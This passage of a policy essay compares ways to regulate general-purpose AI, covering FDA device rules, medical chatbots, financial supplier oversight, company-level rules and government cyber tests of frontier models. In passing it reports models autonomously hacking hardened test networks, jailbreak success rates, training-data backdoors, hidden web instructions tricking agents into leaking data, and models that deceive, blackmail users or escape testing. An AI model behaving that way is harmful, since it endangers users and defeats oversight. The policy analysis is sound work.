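| GPT-4, emergency | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3, emergency | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, intern's plea | 80% | 68% |
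| Llama-3, intern's plea | 36% | 76% |

The plea was mostly unnecessary, because both models had already given device-like advice when the researchers only described an emergency. The extra examples did not consistently help either.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their list of recommendations, in which Llama-3's recommendations include aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

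The study covers only two models, both now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A company could also add filters or restrict the questions its product accepts. The answers did not make GPT-4 a device, because that depends on a product's intended use and the researchers examined only its output. The results matter more to a company that sells a supposedly exempt tool built on a general-purpose model. If the tool regularly gives directives in emergencies, the FDA could cite the tool's design as evidence that the company intends uses beyond those it declares.

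Strict compliance might not be good for patients. Standard advice for bystanders includes calling an ambulance, starting CPR and giving naloxone for an overdose, but software that recommends these steps in an emergency meets the FDA's criteria for a device. A chatbot that avoided such advice would be less useful when someone's life was in danger.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a specific medical use. They also mention the option of authorising the firm, which resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such broad uses, and that authorising a firm would give uncertain guarantees about either.

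### What the FDA has discussed and authorised

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting in November 2024. The topic was generative AI devices over their whole lifecycle, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) reports that the discussion pointed to a potential need for additional regulatory controls. A speaker from Innolitics proposed that the FDA accept less evidence before sale in return for nightly tests afterwards. The 2026 discussion paper invites comment on a similar trade but does not adopt it.

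The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, such as "AI therapists". Members saw significant promise in these tools but worried about how susceptible people are to AI output, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use, according to ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025).

The FDA's limited power also narrowed the committee's discussion. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Yet *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, notes that the FDA does not regulate most of the AI mental health tools available to the public.

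The FDA has since authorised at least one device that uses a large language model. It cleared UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). (Clearance is the usual route for a device similar to one already on sale.) UpDoc's maker announced the clearance only in June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes UpDoc as the first such software with patient-facing language models.

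UpDoc's language model talks with patients by voice or text, while a fixed algorithm adjusts their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. The FDA put the product in the same category as drug dose calculators, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The clearance shows that a language model can form part of an authorised device, but gives little indication of how the FDA would treat one that makes medical decisions itself. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the agency has authorised do not use generative AI.

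UpDoc's clearance also does not make the FDA a regulator of language models. According to the discussion paper, a manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not just the underlying model. The paper suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily send the FDA confidential files on matters such as training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to a file in their own FDA applications, with the supplier's permission.

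The supplier could decline, and the FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency has deliberately left open whether it would need new legal powers for any of these ideas.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Medical AI can also involve state law. In the US, states license doctors and decide who may prescribe medicines, while the FDA regulates medical devices. A pilot in Utah tests the boundary between these powers. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's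 AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

Oversight of the new pilot loosens in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and then checks only a weekly sample.

Utah can decide whether an AI may prescribe under state law, but it cannot exempt software from federal device law. While a physician still approves every prescription, Nolla could argue that its AI is exempt from device law because it only makes recommendations. That argument would fail if the AI analysed photographs of the patient's skin, since software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. Even without image analysis, the argument becomes much weaker after the 100th patient, because prescriptions then take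 effect before a physician reviews them. The state's schedule strengthens the case for FDA regulation by reducing the physician's role.

In its discussion paper, the FDA seems to assume that it has power over such software. Its examples include an AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without supervision, which it ranks as less risky than one that starts emergency stroke treatment. But the January guidance on decision support does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. The most natural reading is that Utah regulates the act of prescribing and the FDA can regulate the software that does it, even if it chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk products. Neither role gives direct power over the supplier of any general-purpose model that such a product uses.

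### How financial regulators reach suppliers

Legislators can give a sector regulator power over a general-purpose model, as they have in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the technology companies they depend on. A bank that uses a model over the internet remains responsible for the risks, and its contract with the supplier must cover matters such as security, access to information and how to end the service.

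The law goes further for suppliers that the financial system depends on heavily. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical, based on how much harm its failure would do, how many important firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. One of the authorities then becomes the lead overseer and can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes.

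If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer cannot directly force the supplier to follow a recommendation. But national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service, which would put considerable pressure on a supplier with many banks as customers.

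The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops general-purpose models and sells access to them through its cloud business, so the list includes part of a major model developer. But the authorities designated these companies as providers of technology services to the financial sector, and did not create a category for models.

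The UK's critical third parties regime lets the Treasury designate a supplier if failure or disruption of its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier directly. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require designated suppliers to test their resilience, report incidents and manage changes to their services safely. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers.

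Both regimes avoid the problem of intended use, because designation depends on how much the financial sector relies on a supplier. The supplier in the example could not escape designation by saying that its model was not meant for lending. But the regimes mainly deal with outages, cyberattacks and other disruptions. An overseer could ask whether an update might stop the bank's loan tool from working, but would not normally check whether the update made the tool recommend worse loans. The designation test would also exclude a small supplier whose model only a few banks used, even if the model was unreliable.

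## Should rules attach to the model or to its use?

Financial overseers can reach the company behind a model because banks and insurers depend on it. Scholars disagree about whether general-purpose AI should normally be regulated this way, through its users, or by placing the main duties on the developer. Most allow exceptions. Wang and colleagues, who make the fullest recent case for regulating use, accept rules on models as a last resort. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating models, but only the most capable ones.

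### Harm depends on the use

Suppose a model sometimes overlooks the word "no" in a document. In the triage assistant, it might read "no chest pain" as chest pain and send a healthy patient ahead of a sick one. In the loan desk tool, it might treat "no missed payments" as a reason for refusal. In a children's story, probably nobody would notice. The supplier can't judge in advance how much the fault matters, because that depends on what people do with the answer. The duties should therefore fall on the medical software company and the bank, which can judge how much it matters in their own tools.

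In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) made this argument against an early EU plan to regulate general-purpose models. He added that good model design cannot settle whether someone should build a particular application at all. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. They argue that assessing the model alone leaves out its users, how a company has built it into a product, and the organisation around it, all of which affect the harm.

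Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some dangers are already in the model when the user gets it. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, a hospital using the model has little chance of detecting the tendency and no means of correcting it. It would also make little sense to put the duty on a user whom the model might blackmail or defraud.

Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules on use are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harms. They mainly have in mind catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon, where a remedy after the event may come too late. They would also allow a required filter that stops image generators from making sexual pictures of real people, which resembles the ban the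 EU adopted in July 2026. The argument from context therefore works well for ordinary errors, but not for dangers that are much the same whoever uses the model.

### A model has no single goal to regulate towards

Older AI tools mostly helped somebody make decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening. Lawmakers could therefore write common rules for them on notice, explanation and discrimination, as Colorado did in 2024. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have no such common function. A writer of children's stories worries about unsuitable content, a lawyer about invented cases and client confidentiality, and a programmer about security holes. These uses share only technical properties of the model, such as its size. Rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

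A few goals are common to all uses. Neither a storytelling app nor a coding assistant needs to give instructions for making a pathogen, and a rule against doing so need not refer to either use. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess four risks of this kind. Wang and colleagues point out that these risks fall under separate bodies of law with their own experts and practices. Biosecurity, for instance, relies on precaution, while copyright law relies on tests that courts have developed over decades. That is a good reason to involve biosecurity experts in writing the rules for models, but it doesn't show that the rules should apply only once somebody uses a model in a particular field.

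Compute is a poor measure of risk, and companies can also avoid rules based on technical proxies by changing their methods. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. These methods may pose equal or greater risks to food safety and the environment. An AI developer could likewise favour methods that need less training compute.

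The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, suggests that Congress have a federal body develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which it could revise over time. Such a definition would track harm more closely than one based on compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous capability triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A government could avoid this by testing models itself, if it had access to them and enough skilled staff.

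### Sector regulators already have knowledge and powers

Regulating use through existing sector regulators avoids the need to build a new authority and teach it medicine, banking and engineering. A medical regulator already knows what a triage error does to a patient. It can inspect companies and take products off the market, and courts have interpreted much of the law it enforces.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules on use would be a light burden. Their example is HB 1709, the Texas bill that would have covered decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare. It defined a decision so broadly that a small step towards one might have counted. An employer might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advert, or for asking a language model to help draft the job description. Companies would also have had to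 answer technical questions about AI that experts struggle with, and some might have decided not to use AI.

Much of this criticism applies more to horizontal rules on use than to sector regulators. HB 1709 had to define important decisions across the whole economy, while a medical regulator starts from an existing definition of a medical device, which an advert for a nurse does not meet. But a narrower definition leaves gaps, because a consumer chatbot can give the same advice about chest pain as the triage assistant and remain outside device law.

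### Engler's proposal to hand over the model

Downstream companies can hardly take full responsibility for a model they can't examine. Most use one by sending questions to the supplier's computers over the internet. Engler therefore proposed that anyone selling a model for a high-risk use, such as hiring, medicine or financial services, should have to give the buyer the model itself and documentation of its training. The buyer could then test it without paying for each question, attack it to find weaknesses, and remove parts it did not need. Because the buyer could do all this, the law could place every duty on the buyer, and lawmakers would not need to define general-purpose AI.

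The proposal would also solve much of the update problem. If the medical software company held its own copy, the triage assistant would change only when the company decided to change it. The company would have to install any repairs itself, but it could test them first.

Suppliers would resist because they charge by use and want to protect their intellectual property. Engler thought the stakes in high-risk fields outweighed these concerns. Model size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The company would need expensive hardware to run the model at the speed an emergency department requires.

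Engler himself raised the most serious difficulty with his plan. He distinguished the harms of commercial products from "proliferation harms", which arise because a model exists and people can easily get hold of it. His examples in 2022 were fake pornography, harassment and disinformation. He conceded that his plan would not reduce these harms and would probably make them mildly worse. For the strongest models of 2026, "mildly" looks too optimistic, because a buyer with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and every additional copy is another target for thieves. The EU's AI Act requires less than Engler's plan, only a written agreement on information and technical access between the supplier and the maker of a high-risk system.

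### Some hazards belong to no sector

The case for regulating models begins with harms that involve no regulated product. A criminal who uses a general-purpose model to break into a company's network offers no product or service for a sector regulator to oversee. The same is true of a person who asks a model for help with a pathogen, or a developer whose model escapes from a test. If the law covers only products in particular fields, no regulator is responsible for checking the model for these dangers beforehand.

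Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons to start with the developer. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may overlook them. Developers find it hard to make a released model safe against every misuse. Capabilities also spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and enforcement that might include licensing. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a government can't decide in advance which sector regulator should oversee it.

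One objection to attaching rules to the model is that the law already forbids hacking and biological weapons, and that authorities can intervene at other points. In Wang and colleagues' account of a biological attack, someone forms an intention and an idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live pathogen, then grows, tests and releases it. A chatbot helps mostly with the early steps. The later ones need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. Wang and colleagues accept that AI could weaken these barriers, for example by finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials, but they expect the physical obstacles to mostly remain.

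This is a good answer for biology, although the possible harm is so large that relying on a single barrier seems unwise. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection, and there is no laboratory to license or supplier to screen. Criminal law helps only if the police can identify and reach the attacker. The model is therefore one of the few places where anyone can intervene before a cyberattack does harm.

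### One fault in many products

A model that overlooks the word "no" carries that fault into every product that relies on it, and each sector regulator may mistake the errors in its own field for a separate problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to deliberate attacks. An attacker might plant material in the training data that makes the model misbehave after a certain event, or hide instructions in a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing private information. Any of these problems could disrupt many systems, even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own.

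Sharing a model can make a disaster more likely even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a triage tool with a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given month. If each tool has its own model and the faults are independent, about two tools fail in an average month, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is below one in ten thousand. If all the tools use one model and the fault lies in that model, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail at once, leaving no neighbouring hospital with a working tool. A regulator that checks only each product's average error rate would see no difference.

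Defenders of use-based rules can answer that other industries handle shared components without a general law on components. If a part fails, the maker of the finished product recalls it and claims the cost from the supplier. Wang and colleagues explain that this approach fits AI models badly. US product liability law generally holds a component supplier responsible if the component itself was defective or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product. To apply this rule, a court must be able to distinguish the component from the rest of the product. Once a company has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the supplier's contribution to a bad answer from the company's, and trying to do so makes a lawsuit long and expensive.

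Product makers can still catch many shared faults. The medical software company could test its assistant on records with negated symptoms and block the feature that fails. But it could not repair the model for the bank, and it would have no duty to tell the bank about the fault. A rule on the model could require the supplier to collect reports of such faults, correct them and warn every customer. The EU's extra duties for the most capable models do not require this, because they cover only systemic risks.

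### Who can examine and change the model

Only the developer knows everything that went into training, and only the developer can change a hosted model for everyone. Companies downstream can add instructions, filters or some training of their own. These may be enough to keep the triage assistant on topic, but they don't protect the supplier's other customers. Wang and colleagues prefer rules on use but do not want to exempt suppliers. They note that suppliers keep control of the core components and that a few suppliers have great market power.

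Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this question harder. Users can freely examine and change their own copies, though the weights do not reveal all the training data. The developer loses control when it releases the model.

If thirty regulators each oversee products that contain general-purpose models, each would need staff who can test such models for deception or hacking ability. Too few people can do this, and the regulators would repeat one another's work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" the cyber, biological, surveillance and loss-of-control risks of the most advanced models.

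This supports a central team of testers more clearly than it supports a law on models. Such a team could advise thirty sector regulators without having any power over developers, but it would depend on developers for access and could not stop a release. It also would not replace sector experts, because specialists in network security have no particular knowledge of how a nurse should respond to a doubtful triage score.

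### A test that no sector regulator would run

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Unlike those networks, it had no weak point that the designers had planted for a model to find.

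The institute spent five months on the network, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The three OpenAI models in the test did very differently:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
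|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

A medical regulator checking a triage assistant based on GPT-6.2 Astra would test it on descriptions of patients. A banking supervisor would look at loan decisions. Neither would have a reason to ask whether the model could take over a company's network, and even a perfect triage score would not show whether it could. The institute could measure this ability without knowing what anyone planned to use the model for. So at least one important property belongs to the model and can be measured without a context of use, contrary to the general claim that evaluators can learn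 little from a model in isolation.

The test measures what an attacker could gain by getting past the models' cyber safeguards or stealing their weights. Its result does not directly predict the number of real attacks, because the institute switched those safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

How well the safeguards work is a separate question, also for the developer. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. On a set of attempts to get round this training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker can try repeatedly, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would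 be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a whole attack needs many useful answers, but it shows why refusals are not enough on their own. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

A hospital or a bank can't do any of this for the public, because the attacker isn't their customer. OpenAI can, but only while people use the model through its own service.

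The institute's test also did not decide whether the model could go on sale. It took place from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch. OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute's results supported that rating. Testing the model itself therefore produced important knowledge, but a rule would still have to set the consequences of the results.

### Removing a capability before release

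Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced a harder version of the problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the weights. Once the weights were public, it would not be able to monitor accounts or withdraw the model, so any safeguard had to be built into the model before release.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot's model became better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The improvement came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

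The company then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

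| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without cuts scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts erased only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The model probably learned most of the skill from ordinary programming, which Moonshot could not have removed without ruining a coding product.

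This is good evidence that a developer can apply a safeguard that nobody downstream can, but also that the safeguard may not go very far. Users with enough expertise could also train the missing material back in, and an attacker could instead choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test. One company's restraint achieves little if its rivals do not follow, which is an argument for a common rule. That rule would have to bind developers in several countries, since people anywhere can download an open model.

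Moonshot did not want an open-weight release to advance the hacking abilities of available models. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by judging it to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Comparing against closed models is a reasonable principle for a single company, but it allows more capable open models whenever closed models improve. A few months after GPT-6.2 Astra, it could permit the release of an open model that can break into hardened networks.

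The leap from Kimi K3 also matters for deciding what should trigger rules on models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources used in its initial training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. A law based only on a compute threshold might treat the two alike, although K3 solved a third of the hacking tasks and K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths. A requirement to retest models after major changes would have caught the difference.

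Sector regulators still have a role in protecting the organisations that cyberattacks target. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience. A health or banking regulator can require hospitals or banks to do so, which protects them whichever model the attacker uses. Moonshot's cuts achieved so little that such defences may matter more than any legal requirement on open models.

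### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to attach rules to the large companies that develop the most advanced models. They argue, in part, that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. The company might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures.

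Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company might have one model that is skilled at acting autonomously but lacks the knowledge to make pathogens, and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass a test that the two together would fail. Likewise, hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, though none crosses a threshold alone.

A rule on companies also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or offering. It would also report before taking any step likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether it called the step a new model, an update or a new product. For suppliers that revise their models several times a year, this seems more practical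 than a fresh legal classification each time.

One objection to rules triggered by a company's research spending is that the company might split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends enough to be covered. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and so few firms work at this level that the split would be obvious.

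They admit that they have no very good answer to the other objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. They maintain that the leading companies would still need special oversight, because their models would bring new dangers first. For capabilities that do spread, they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, have open models that are strong at exploiting software flaws, and a US statute might not reach these companies, either because they spend less than the threshold or because they are in China.

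Rules about a company's procedures also work only if the procedures are good. ARI, a US advocacy group, complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. The complaint about the law fits the US better than the EU, where the law imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks. A regulator that oversees companies would need its own standards, or it would only check that developers kept their latest promises.

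Such standards could come from a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The Cato Institute points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities brokers in this way. Lawfare describes a version for AI that would bind all developers of the most advanced models. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The industry would bring expertise that governments lack. The usual worries are that companies would capture the body or that its rules would stifle them. Capture looks like the bigger danger because the body would have only a handful of large members.

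A sector regulator would also learn little about a particular product from company-level oversight. A developer with excellent security and honest reporting could still have a model that misreads triage notes. The FDA has tried a form of company-level review for medical software, but it did so to speed up decisions about products with a medical purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

### Which risks each approach can reach

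The table compares what each approach could reach if lawmakers designed it well. Existing laws often cover less.

| Risk | Rules on use, through sector regulators | Rules on the model | Rules on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong triage advice or loan decisions | Yes | Barely; the test needs a specific use | Barely |
| One fault in products across several fields | In part; each regulator sees its own field | Yes, if duties cover ordinary errors | Yes, if duties cover ordinary errors |
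| Cyberattack with a model on the developer's service | Only by strengthening likely victims | Yes, through testing, refusals and monitoring | Yes, by the same means |
| Cyberattack with a downloaded model | Only by strengthening likely victims | Only before release, and only in part | Only before release, if the developer is large enough |
| Help with a biological weapon | In part, through laboratories and suppliers of materials | Yes, at the stage of information and planning | Yes, at the same stage |
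| Loss of control during internal testing | No | Only if duties begin before release | Yes |
| Theft of training methods, or sabotage by staff | No | In part, through security duties | Yes |
| Dangerous model from a small developer | Only once it is in a regulated product | Yes, if the trigger catches it | No, if the trigger is high spending |

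## Why did medical regulators begin by requiring algorithms to be locked?

A medical regulator is better placed than an overseer of models to judge a triage assistant's advice, but its judgement applies only to the version it examined. The FDA's system suits devices that change only when the maker deliberately changes them, not software that keeps learning in use. The first medical AI products the FDA authorised typically used algorithms that had stopped learning before they went on sale.

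### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It exempts many simple devices from review before sale. The others mostly take one of three routes:

- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This is the usual route for moderate-risk devices, and many need no clinical trial.
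- De Novo classification. This is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no existing device to compare it with. If the FDA accepts the device, it creates a new category, and later makers can seek 510(k) clearance by comparison with it.
- Premarket approval. This is for the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

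ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist, took the De Novo route in 2018. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that the software detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of patients without one (its specificity).

### When a change needs a new application

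The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. For software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers changes that create or alter a risk of significant harm, alter the safeguards against such harm, or significantly affect clinical performance. A device with premarket approval needs a supplementary application for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Makers record smaller changes in their own files.

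ContaCT's maker would probably have to apply again even for an improvement, such as retraining that raised the software's sensitivity from 87% to 93%. This is reasonable because the maker might be mistaken about the improvement, or the software might be finding more blockages only by raising more false alarms.

If the software retrained itself every night on that day's patients, each morning's version might need its own application, and hospitals would be using a different version by the time the FDA finished its review. Freezing the algorithm solved this problem because the version on sale was then the one the maker had tested. The FDA did not need a separate ban on learning. An interviewee in *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* describes such algorithms as trained and then "cemented", since otherwise nobody could check why the software had changed its answers.

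The rule also discouraged ordinary updates. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) expected makers to avoid updates because of the cost and effort, and because asking to change a product suggests that the current version is deficient. Delay can also be a serious obstacle. In China, a first registration for moderate- or high-risk devices typically takes about 18 months, or 36 with clinical trials, according to *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024). Even a process several times faster would be too slow for a model that its supplier revises every few months.

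### Between locked and continuously learning

The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Both a simple look-up table and a large neural network can be locked. A continuously learning, or adaptive, algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may produce different results today and next month.

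The FDA separates this process into learning, in which the algorithm works out a change from new data, and updating, in which the changed version goes into use. Many products fall between the two extremes, depending on how these steps happen.

| Case | What happens | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | The maker retrains the algorithm, tests it and releases a new version | Locked between releases |
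| Tuning to one hospital | The software adjusts to local patients or to a doctor's preferences | Locked if this happens once, at installation; continuously learning if it goes on |
| Automatic updates | The software learns, checks the result and installs the new version by a set procedure | Continuously learning, even if it updates only once a month |

Tuning can also make the same product more accurate at one hospital than at another, so a single trial no longer describes its accuracy at both.

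General-purpose models fit these definitions badly. A language model with fixed parameters often generates its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently even though it does not change with use. A supplier's update can also change the triage assistant even though it has not learned from its patients.

### How a locked model loses accuracy

A locked algorithm stays the same while the hospital around it changes. Sometimes the mix of cases changes, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts using the algorithm on much older patients than those in the training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The relationship between the data and the disease can also change, which is called concept drift. During a pandemic, for example, a fever and low blood oxygen may point to a different illness than they did the year before.

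*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies, therefore advises testing a tool on the patients it will serve before introducing it, and monitoring its accuracy afterwards. It says monitoring is even more important if the tool continues to learn.

In *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science*, Connor, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how a locked model performed over two decades of new cases. Most of the team worked at the FDA. Their model, a research tool rather than a medical device, predicted from a drug's chemical structure whether it could injure the liver. They trained the model on drugs approved before 1997 and tested it on 249 later ones, with a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

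| Drugs approved in | Score of the locked model |
|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 0.376 |
| 1999–2001 | 0.538 |
| 2002–2004 | 0.213 |
| 2005–2007 | 0.436 |
| 2008–2019 | 0.106 |

The model was almost useless for the newest drugs. But the decline was far from steady, and each group contained only 44 to 61 drugs, so chance could easily move a score by 0.1 or more. Retraining on newer drugs improved the results for only one group, the drugs from 2002 to 2004, and made little difference for the newest. Locking can leave a model out of date, but retraining it on new data does not necessarily fix the problem.

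### What the FDA proposed in 2019 and 2021

In the 2019 paper, the FDA acknowledged that it had not designed its traditional approach for adaptive algorithms. It proposed that a maker could submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application. The plan would set out what the maker expected to change and how it would keep the device safe. The agency had already tried the idea with some genetic sequencing tests.

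A maker would only have to document a change that stayed within the plan. If a change went beyond the plan but kept the same intended use, the FDA might do a "focused review" of a revised plan. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, software that tracks how scars heal could not become software that diagnoses skin cancer, because a mistake would be far more dangerous.

In return, makers would have to monitor how their devices performed in real use, report to the FDA periodically and tell users what had changed. The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to implement the proposal. The paper was only a request for comments and did not change the rules.

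The FDA responded to those comments in its action plan of January 2021. The plan was non-binding, according to ACR's *FDA Releases AI ML Action Plan*, from the American College of Radiology. It contained five actions:

- draft guidance on predetermined change control plans;
- work with industry and experts on good practice in machine learning;
- more openness towards patients and other users;
- research into ways of finding bias and making algorithms cope better with changing conditions;
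- pilot projects on monitoring performance in real use.

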